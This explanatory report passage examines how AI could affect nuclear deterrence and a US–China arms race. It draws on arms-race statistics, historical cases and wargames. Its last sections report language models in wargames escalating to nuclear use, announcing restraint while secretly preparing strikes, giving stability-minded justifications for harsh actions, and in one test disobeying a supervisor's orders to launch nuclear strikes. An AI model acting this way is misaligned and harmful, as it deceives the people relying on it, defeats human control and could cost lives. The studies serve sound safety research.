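AI could make such disbelief rarer. Horowitz warns that a military that trusts its warning software may employ fewer watch officers, and those who remain may leave the judgement to the machine. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system trusted it too much to tell friend from foe, which led to deadly attacks on their own side. Engineers must also train warning software on simulations, because they have no records of real nuclear attacks. An enemy may also hack the system or feed it false signals.

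A crisis makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a warning system detects nearly every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance of an attack on any day might be one in a million in calm times, and about 99% of alarms would then be false. In a crisis the chance might rise to one in a thousand, and only about 9% would be false. An officer who dismissed an alarm in a crisis would therefore usually be wrong, but one who believed a false alarm could start a war.

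Software that reduces false alarms can still raise the risk of a mistaken launch if officers become more likely to act on the alarms that remain. If a country has ten false alarms in a decade and a 1 per cent chance of launching on each, its risk of a mistaken launch in that decade is about 10 per cent. If AI reduces the alarms to one but officers have a 20 per cent chance of acting on it, the risk doubles.

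Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In the second, officers may ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning, though a little excess doubt may be a useful safeguard. This pattern is only a rough outline, and a military could go back to trusting too much whenever it received a new model.

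Skeptics of these fears reply that armed forces want their systems to work, so they test them, dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, and know that algorithms have weaknesses. This is a good reason to doubt that China or the United States will let software launch missiles. It is less reassuring when software only advises, because SIPRI warns that such software can bias a leader towards acting while leaving its own reasoning unclear. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a human can still order a launch because of a false warning.

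### Guessing at a rival's software

Kania pointed out that satellites can't detect improvements in target-recognition software. Altmann and Sauer argue that no state would let a rival inspect the software in its weapons, and that an inspection would prove little anyway because the owner could change the software back within minutes.

Suppose Chinese planners think there is a 10 per cent chance that secret American software could destroy each of their 100 launchers with 99 per cent probability. Otherwise, they think it could destroy only about half. The chance of losing all 100 is then under 4 per cent. A cautious planner may still build hundreds of launchers and put more of them on alert, because losing them all would leave China defenceless.

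The same uncertainty should discourage an American attack. If US planners also put the chance of complete success at 4 per cent, a first strike would be far too risky. They might know their software better than the Chinese do, but they can't test it against real Chinese launchers in wartime. Hidden software becomes more dangerous in a crisis if one side does something ambiguous, such as moving its launchers out of their garages, and the other assumes the worst.

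Horowitz argues that a country's confidence in its second strike largely determines what risks it will take with AI. A country that fears losing its weapons may automate the old, slow procedures that a more confident country can keep. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to do this. China is much less vulnerable than either, but if American AI made its leaders less confident in their second strike, they might adopt the kind of automation that Americans have most reason to fear.

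Distrust of officers could have the same effect, and it may already draw Chinese leaders to using AI in command. Horowitz notes that machines reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order.

### How AI could steady deterrence

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019) examined the dangers of autonomy in nuclear forces but also concluded that autonomy, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

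Better warning is probably the most valuable of these uses. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and officers need ten to confirm the launch, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed it in two minutes would give them 23, and they could use the extra time to check another sensor or call the other capital. Better software could also recognise more false alarms. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that it could reduce the chance of missing a real attack, which would make a surprise strike less likely to succeed and therefore less attractive. Kania thought better warning could reassure China in particular.

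Leaders may waste the extra time, or have less of it because missiles have become faster. But a country could gain this benefit without anyone giving up control, by running AI alongside its existing sensors and keeping the same officers.

AI could also make retaliation more certain. Software could reroute messages around destroyed communications centres, plan unpredictable routes for mobile launchers and design better decoys. Uncrewed submarines could stay at sea for months, which might appeal to a country with few crewed ones. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon. But an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to deal with a fault or question an order. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command said he wanted the new B-21 bomber to carry a crew on nuclear missions.

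The most extreme proposal is automatic retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes the American writers Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based "automated strategic response system". With such a system, an enemy would gain nothing by killing the president. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, although experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, it would have looked for signs of a nuclear attack and tried to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would have given local commanders the authority to launch.

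Such a system could calm a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike, because it would no longer have to fire early. But a false alarm combined with a communications failure could then start a nuclear war. For China, more survivable communications and more submarines would provide much of the same reassurance with less risk.

The third benefit would be calmer decisions. Tired, angry and badly trained people make mistakes, and software could remind leaders of evidence they had overlooked or suggest responses short of war. Even *Against racing to AGI*, which is mostly about the dangers, notes that systems trained to be reliable or rational might reduce the risk of war. Whether they would depends on how they behave under pressure, which experiments would have to test.

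On the whole, the benefits are most convincing when AI gives people more information or time, and least convincing when it replaces them. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview recorded in November 2025, Lalwani, a former White House official, and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, thought that AI probably wouldn't end nuclear deterrence but could still cause arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times.

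### What Chinese writers think

Chinese authors in Su and Yuan's collection discuss using AI to analyse intelligence, support commanders and make missile launchers more autonomous. One thinks more autonomous nuclear launchers are technically achievable, and that the main obstacles are reliability, law, public opinion and whether the military would trust them.

Policy experts, academics and some PLA officers generally agreed that AI should only assist in strategic command and that humans should make the final decision, even if AI improves rapidly. But these are unofficial opinions. China's 2021 position paper calls for human control of weapons without explicitly mentioning nuclear command.

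Several authors worry about unexplained errors, a concern Bresnick also found in Chinese defence journals. One adds that officers would find it hard to intervene if an intelligent warning system raised a false alarm. Another warns that an enemy could contaminate the training data so that the system misclassifies its inputs.

Analysts disagree about whether AI threatens China's ability to retaliate. The pessimists think AI could help an advanced country find and destroy hidden launchers, perhaps with conventional weapons. One describes the result as "unilateral guaranteed destruction", a play on mutual assured destruction. Another argues that AI only has to make retaliation less credible to start an arms race and increase the pressure to strike first.

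The sceptics expect AI to matter mainly in conventional war. They argue that finding another major power's nuclear weapons is much harder in practice than in theory, that better surveillance would not fundamentally change how many survive, and that AI does little to stop missiles from reaching their targets. On this view, the United States, Russia and China would all keep the ability to retaliate, so none would have a reason to strike first.

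The sceptics seem right about the present, for the reasons Horowitz gives about submarines and mobile launchers. But the pessimists' argument requires only that Chinese leaders fear a disarming strike, even if one wouldn't work. China's build-up fits that fear, although Beijing had other reasons to expand its arsenal, including American missile defences. The Chinese literature is also not fully independent of the Western debate. For example, two PLA analysts based their list of nuclear uses on an article by James Johnson, a scholar based in Britain.

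### What racing adds

AI could create most of these dangers even if it developed slowly. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race makes them worse because it leaves less time to calm crises and negotiate limits, raises tension and makes safety a lower priority. The paper uses a simple set of payoffs to assess whether racing is worth it.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs as supporters of racing see them | Payoffs after the authors' objections |
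|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The numbers only rank the outcomes. The authors lower the payoff when both sides race to reflect catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A rival might steal the winner's AI model, sabotage its data centres or be too close behind.

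The new payoffs turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a trust dilemma, in which a country gains nothing by racing alone but is still better off racing if its rival races. The authors reply that restraint makes a rival less likely to race, and that agreements or threats of sabotage could help. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

Secure nuclear forces would make restraint easier. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argued in their interview with Rodriguez that even a much stronger rival can coerce a country only so far if that country can still retaliate. With secure nuclear forces, China would have less reason to treat defeat in the AI race as a threat to its survival, or to start a preventive war to avoid it. This gives the United States an unusual reason not to use AI to hunt Chinese missile submarines. Success would make China more afraid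 of losing the race and therefore more dangerous to the United States.

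## What past arms races show

Past arms races offer limited evidence on whether fear of falling behind makes states more likely to fight. Political scientists have counted how often races since 1816 ended in war. Governments have also left records of times they overestimated a rival or considered attacking its weapons programme. None of these cases involved AI, and many happened before nuclear weapons existed.

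### Counting wars

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see which became wars. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. The results attracted a lot of attention because campaigners were then pressing for nuclear disarmament.

Wallace estimated how fast each country's military spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates to get a single score. The score would be 100 if both countries were increasing spending by 10 per cent a year, but also if one was increasing it by 50 per cent and the other by only 2. The political scientist Paul Diehl and other critics objected that this method could count a one-sided build-up as a race.

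They also objected to how Wallace counted the world wars. Wallace treated each pair of opposing countries as a separate case, so a war between four countries and three others could produce twelve cases. Most of the evidence for the link came from the two world wars. One of the cases was the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945, at the end of a war that had begun years earlier.

In 1983 Diehl repeated the study with a stricter definition of an arms race, which required both countries to have raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years before the dispute. Under that definition, the link almost disappeared. Susan Sample's 1997 article *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* tested several definitions on several lists of disputes. It found a positive and statistically significant link every time, and removing the controversial world-war pairs changed little.

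| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82 per cent) | 3 of 71 (4 per cent) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23 per cent) | 9 of 73 (12 per cent) |
| Sample's 1997 article, using Diehl's definition | 14 of 53 (26 per cent) | 17 of 204 (8 per cent) |

If arms races made no difference, a gap as large as Diehl's would appear by chance about 30 per cent of the time. For Sample's larger set of disputes, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. Sample's figures therefore support a much weaker version of Wallace's conclusion. Disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely as other disputes to end in war, but nearly three-quarters of them did not.

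### Whether racing causes war

Two countries that hate each other may both buy weapons and then fight, even if the weapons did not affect the decision to fight. Suppose 30 per cent of disputes between bitter enemies become wars, and 10 per cent of disputes between other countries do, with or without an arms race. Each group has 100 disputes, and 60 of those between bitter enemies follow a race, compared with 10 of the others. In the combined figures, 27 per cent of disputes after a race become wars, against 16 per cent of the rest, even though racing did not change the chance of war in either group.

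In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked researchers to test whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Later studies tried to separate the effect of arms races from that of hostility by considering which countries were long-standing rivals. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou reviewed this work and found that its findings still conflicted. Some researchers saw arms races as a secondary but important factor within rivalries. Sample found that before 1946, mutual military build-ups were associated with war even after accounting for rivalry.

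Studying only disputes could also make arms races look more dangerous than they are, because it leaves out any race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race, and 20 have a dispute, of which 5 become wars. Another 100 pairs don't race, and 60 have a dispute, of which 6 become wars. Disputes between the pairs that raced are more than twice as likely to become wars, but those pairs fight slightly fewer wars overall.

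Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this problem by first identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 and then checking what followed. Their list of 71 races is now in peacesciencer, a software package for conflict researchers, as *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*. They found that races made disputes and wars more likely rather than deterring them. But only 13 of the 79 wars in roughly the same period followed an arms race.

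The best evidence on the other side is *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), which covers 161 countries over 75 years. It found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the next few years. A 12 per cent increase in spending went with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied, so that is a fall to about 25.5 per cent. Countries tend to arm when they expect a war, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of any short-term rise is fairly convincing.

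But Benmelech and Monteiro measured spending rather than arms races, and most of the conflicts in their data were civil wars. Between pairs of countries, they found that spending had no significant effect on direct conflict. Higher spending reduced the risk only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. In the long term, the same 12 per cent increase went with a 3.6 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict for democracies and a 0.84 per cent rise for autocracies. These findings are only mildly reassuring about a race between the United States and China.

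### A race that nearly led to preventive war

Spending figures can't show why a government bought its weapons. Nioutsikos and colleagues therefore use "mutual military buildup" for two countries arming at the same time, and "arms race" only when each is arming to compete with the other. They give a naval race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire as an example of what spending figures don't show.

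After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships were due to arrive first. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the chief of staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began seriously exploring an attack before the Ottoman ships arrived. Then the First World War broke out and Britain seized the ships, which removed the reason to attack. A statistical study would count this as a race that did not cause a war.

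An article in War on the Rocks argues that arms races don't cause wars, and that every war after a build-up resulted from the weakness of the country that was attacked. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* says the 1930s seemed to support this, since Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. But the Greek plan fits both views. Greece would have attacked because the Ottomans were still weak and the arms race would soon make them stronger.

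An AI race is more likely to prompt an early attack if one side expects a decisive new capability on a known date. Greek leaders knew roughly when the dreadnoughts would arrive and what they could do. Nobody knows this about the next generation of military AI, so it is harder to argue for attacking before a deadline. Leaders who believed a forecast of superintelligence within a year might still feel they faced a deadline.

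### How far the statistics apply to China and the United States

The strongest results come from before 1945. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) found no pattern of escalation among major states after the Second World War, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since then that a statistical study could hardly find one. Nuclear deterrence is a likely explanation for the change. If so, the lack of escalation since 1945 depends on the second-strike forces that AI might weaken.

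Sample also found that territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than other disputes in nearly all circumstances. The most dangerous dispute between the United States and China is over Taiwan, which Beijing considers its own territory. That makes an AI race between them more worrying than one between rivals who only compete for markets.

These studies also measure something different from the AI race. China's official military budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, so on official figures the rivalry would not have met Diehl's definition of an arms race, whatever the Pentagon spent. Most of the money for AI comes from companies and doesn't appear in military budgets. The historical link is therefore more relevant to the two countries' purchases of drones and missiles than to their competition over language models.

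### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets would deploy.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBMs the agencies expected |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 in the early 1960s |
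| February 1960 | 140 to 200 ready to launch by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union had about four operational launchers in 1961, not counting pads at its test site, so the February 1960 estimate was at least 35 times too high.

The agencies had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could build, because they had seen very little of what the Soviet Union had deployed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. President Eisenhower doubted this, partly because of secret photographs from U-2 spy planes, which he did not publish.

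American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960 and covered far more of the Soviet Union than spy planes had. US estimates of Soviet missile numbers then fell sharply, but the American build-up continued. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev was secretly placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to protect the island and partly to make up for a shortage of ICBMs. The resulting crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Mistaken US estimates of Soviet missile strength had helped produce the American lead, and so contributed to the Soviet deployment. They were only part of the cause, because the United States had also started developing Minuteman for other reasons.

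The missile gap, when the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force, is the best historical support for Kania's prediction that rivals will overestimate each other's military AI. Chinese defence writers seem to have overestimated American military AI in the same way. The United States discovered its error from satellite images because launch pads, unlike the software inside a drone, are large and have to stand in the open.

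Civilian AI is easier to judge than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can test a published model. An error as large as the missile gap is therefore more likely in estimates of secret military systems, unreleased models and computing power.

AI companies can gain from alarm about a rival, as the Air Force did, and they can respond to it much faster. The United States needed years to build Minuteman missiles, but a company that hears an exaggerated rumour about a Chinese model could cut the safety tests on its own model that week.

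### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, most of which took place during wars that were already under way. Their *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. That count leaves out American strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and 1998, after the Gulf War.

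Governments have considered such attacks much more often than they have carried them out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes plans or serious discussions in the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, Egypt, South Korea and Libya that did not lead to a strike. In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute.

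The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Kennedy seriously considered it in the early 1960s, and the options included small nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons.

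Fuhrmann identifies two conditions that make an attack more likely, a history of violent conflict and an authoritarian target. China meets both from the US perspective, since it has an authoritarian government and fought the United States in the Korean War. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. But none of the targets in that study had nuclear weapons, so the finding can't show that a government would risk nuclear retaliation.

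In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear sites was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries then exchanged direct strikes in 2024. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States bombed three of the sites, including an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Because the attack followed direct fighting, it fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's theory better than their forecast.

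They had also warned that Iran's programme was too spread out to destroy easily. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. Afterwards, international inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Harvard's Belfer Center had warned that an attack can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

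### From reactors to data centres

A data centre could be attacked even if a company owned it. In 1981 Israel destroyed an officially civilian Iraqi reactor that France had supplied and international inspectors monitored. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which a West German company had begun building.

Attacking an AI programme would probably achieve less than attacking a nuclear one. Israel could delay the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes by destroying one reactor in each country. Destroying Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would eliminate many chips, but not necessarily every copy of a model trained there. A thorough attack would also have to hit the data centres that Chinese companies use in countries such as Malaysia. If the developer had already published the model, the attacker could not remove it from circulation.

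Timing an attack on an AI project would be even harder. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to building a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally. At a similarly early stage, an AI project would look like an ordinary business. By the time it was clearly dangerous, its developers might have copied the model or started using it to defend their networks.

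The record therefore makes a peacetime missile strike on a Chinese or American data centre look unlikely. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at an Israeli reactor during the Gulf War and missed. Covert sabotage is more plausible because the attacker can hope to avoid blame.

A government can respond to the threat of an attack even if its rival never carries one out. In October 1969 many Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a Soviet surprise attack, and the military went on high alert.

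## What wargames and experiments show

The United States and China have never faced each other in a crisis with large numbers of autonomous weapons on both sides, so researchers have invented such crises and asked security experts, students or language models to make the decisions. These games can reveal ways a war could start that nobody had thought of, but not how likely they are, because the designers choose the crisis and different players might make different decisions.

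### RAND's crisis with autonomous forces

For RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players represented China, the United States and US allies such as Japan, all of which had AI and many uncrewed weapons. Junichi Fukuda described the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central decision-support system. This did little harm, because the carrier was not very modern and hardly depended on the system.
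2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fire without human approval. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt its submarines, China shot them down.
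5. The allies sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said that if the game had gone on, it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and put machines at the front, while China left many decisions to AI but had people aboard its vessels. RAND considered China's arrangement more dangerous because people have no time to intervene in decisions made at machine speed, and deaths create pressure to retaliate. But the allies' more cautious arrangement let China decide when to escalate.

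Removing people from the front also changed what each move signalled. The Chinese players may have thought it was safe to sink an uncrewed cargo ship because nobody would die, but the sinking brought in the forces that later sank their submarine. RAND concluded that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones. Players tried to signal instead by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, as the allies did with their missile defences. RAND expected machines to be bad at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

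The game is better evidence about misunderstanding than about speed. RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but a blockade and a submarine campaign are not split-second reactions. The allies decided for themselves to sink the submarine, so human judgement also contributed to the escalation.

A later game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution was about preventing such accidents. It was set during a South China Sea crisis in about 2030, in which an American carrier group supports the Philippines and both superpowers deploy many drones and uncrewed vessels (Breaking Defense, 2024). The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. An American drone that keeps its distance is less likely to hit a Chinese one, even if the Chinese drone follows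 no such rule.

### Not knowing how good a rival's AI is

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in 2023 as a randomised experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised a fictional country, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack.

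The designers had fixed Purple's moves in advance. After an initial crisis, Purple fired missiles at two of the ally's bases. In the last round it used conventional weapons against Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields. Some players, chosen at random, received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI, while the others learned only that its level was unknown.

The two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, and both combined diplomacy with military and economic pressure. The groups differed clearly in the last round, when players who did not know how good Purple's AI was chose a more forceful conventional response. They argued that hitting hard might end the fighting, and they wanted to make up for what they didn't know.

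A game with 29 players is too small to support CSIS's view that the results ran counter to claims that AI creates a security dilemma. Even if ignorance of Purple's AI doubled the share of players who chose a risky option, from 30 to 60 per cent, a standard statistical test with 14 or 15 people in each group would miss the effect about two times in three. Purple also had AI in both versions, so the game could not show whether a rival's AI makes a crisis worse. It also did not test how officials react to news that a rival has taken the lead.

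The last round still gives some support to Kania's worry about improvements that a rival can't see. The players became more aggressive when they were uncertain about their rival's software, though in theory such uncertainty should make a government more hesitant to attack. However, they already considered themselves at war by then.

A much larger game, with 580 players, dealt with hacking instead of AI (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*). In the game's crisis, a side might have a secret way into its rival's nuclear command network, or a weakness in its own. Fear of a weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players were more dangerous when they trusted their own hacking too much, because they then attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Weakness in their own network also encouraged some players to give launch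 authority to local commanders or machines, much as Horowitz expects insecure nuclear states to do with AI.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 researchers began to publish studies of wargames in which language models made the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented nations over 14 days. Each day, each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with a single model controlling all eight nations in each run. Each run began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

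All five models escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even when the world began at peace. The nations tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. But as Fujimoto and Benz note, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The same model also ran every nation, so if it tended to overreact, each nation's overreaction would have provoked more from the others. A real crisis would probably involve different models on each side.

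This was partly an old problem. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research that found heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. One suggested reason was that the programs gave too little weight to harms of war that are hard to quantify, such as grief and guilt.

Rivera's games had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), gave a fictional US-China crisis to 107 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario considerably affected the models' answers. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

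*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with students at American universities in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, each model made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have produced about as much agreement.

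Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Yet the models' justifications were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A commander who read only the justification could easily mistake a harsh recommendation for a mild one.

An AI model can also encourage aggression by seeming too mild. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared an AI-run US National Security Council with a human one in a game about Taiwan. The team playing China moved more aggressively against the AI council, partly because that council seemed inclined to avoid a confrontation. The human council decided not to defend two small Taiwanese islands by force, but it escorted ships through China's blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The institute warned that the China team, made up of Americans,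 may have assumed Chinese leaders would think as they did.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known games with newer models are in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

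On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and told only that model.

The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each step or went further. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the rival's homeland.

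| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

The headlines used a higher figure. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games, counting any game in which either side used the weapons. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and simulated accidents caused the other two, though in both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme option.

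Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents reduced their violence after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and after 18 per cent of those that involved tactical use or worse. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly.

Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Striking before a deadline resembles the Greek plan to attack before the Ottoman dreadnoughts arrived. GPT-5.2's early restraint also misled its opponents, which predicted more restraint just before it struck.

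Payne also found that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But they were at least partly repeating what Payne had told them, so this is weaker evidence for the theory of preventive war than if they had come up with the idea themselves. In one game, Claude justified an attack by noting that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Payne had also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic play.

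### Why the results conflict

Two other studies published in 2026 also tested GPT-5.2. They measured somewhat different things, but the range of results is still remarkable.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis with no deadline | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis with a deadline | Every game |
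| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a nuclear strike would certainly win | Every run in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five courses of action for a real country | Under 2 per cent of answers |

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The instructions did not mention civilians, and said that the country's leaders expected to win and that retaliation was impossible. A player who cared only about winning would always launch, so the test measured whether a model would hold back for any other reason. Five of the nine launched in most runs, whatever the scenario.

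*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight American and Chinese models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ran from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

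Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie blame the models' training data, since nuclear strategists have written far more about threats than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the data.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the games instead. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their own game, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

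They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their models set their own goals in the first two versions, and the models could describe any move instead of picking from a list. The other studies suggest that the goals are a more likely cause of the different results than the list. Jensen's models, like Payne's, picked from a list but hardly ever used nuclear weapons, while Touchent's had orders to win and often used them. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

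If goals and instructions cause much of the escalation, militaries could reduce it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical changes that substantially reduced escalation in a wargame taken from an earlier study. But instructions do not always work. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 test of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

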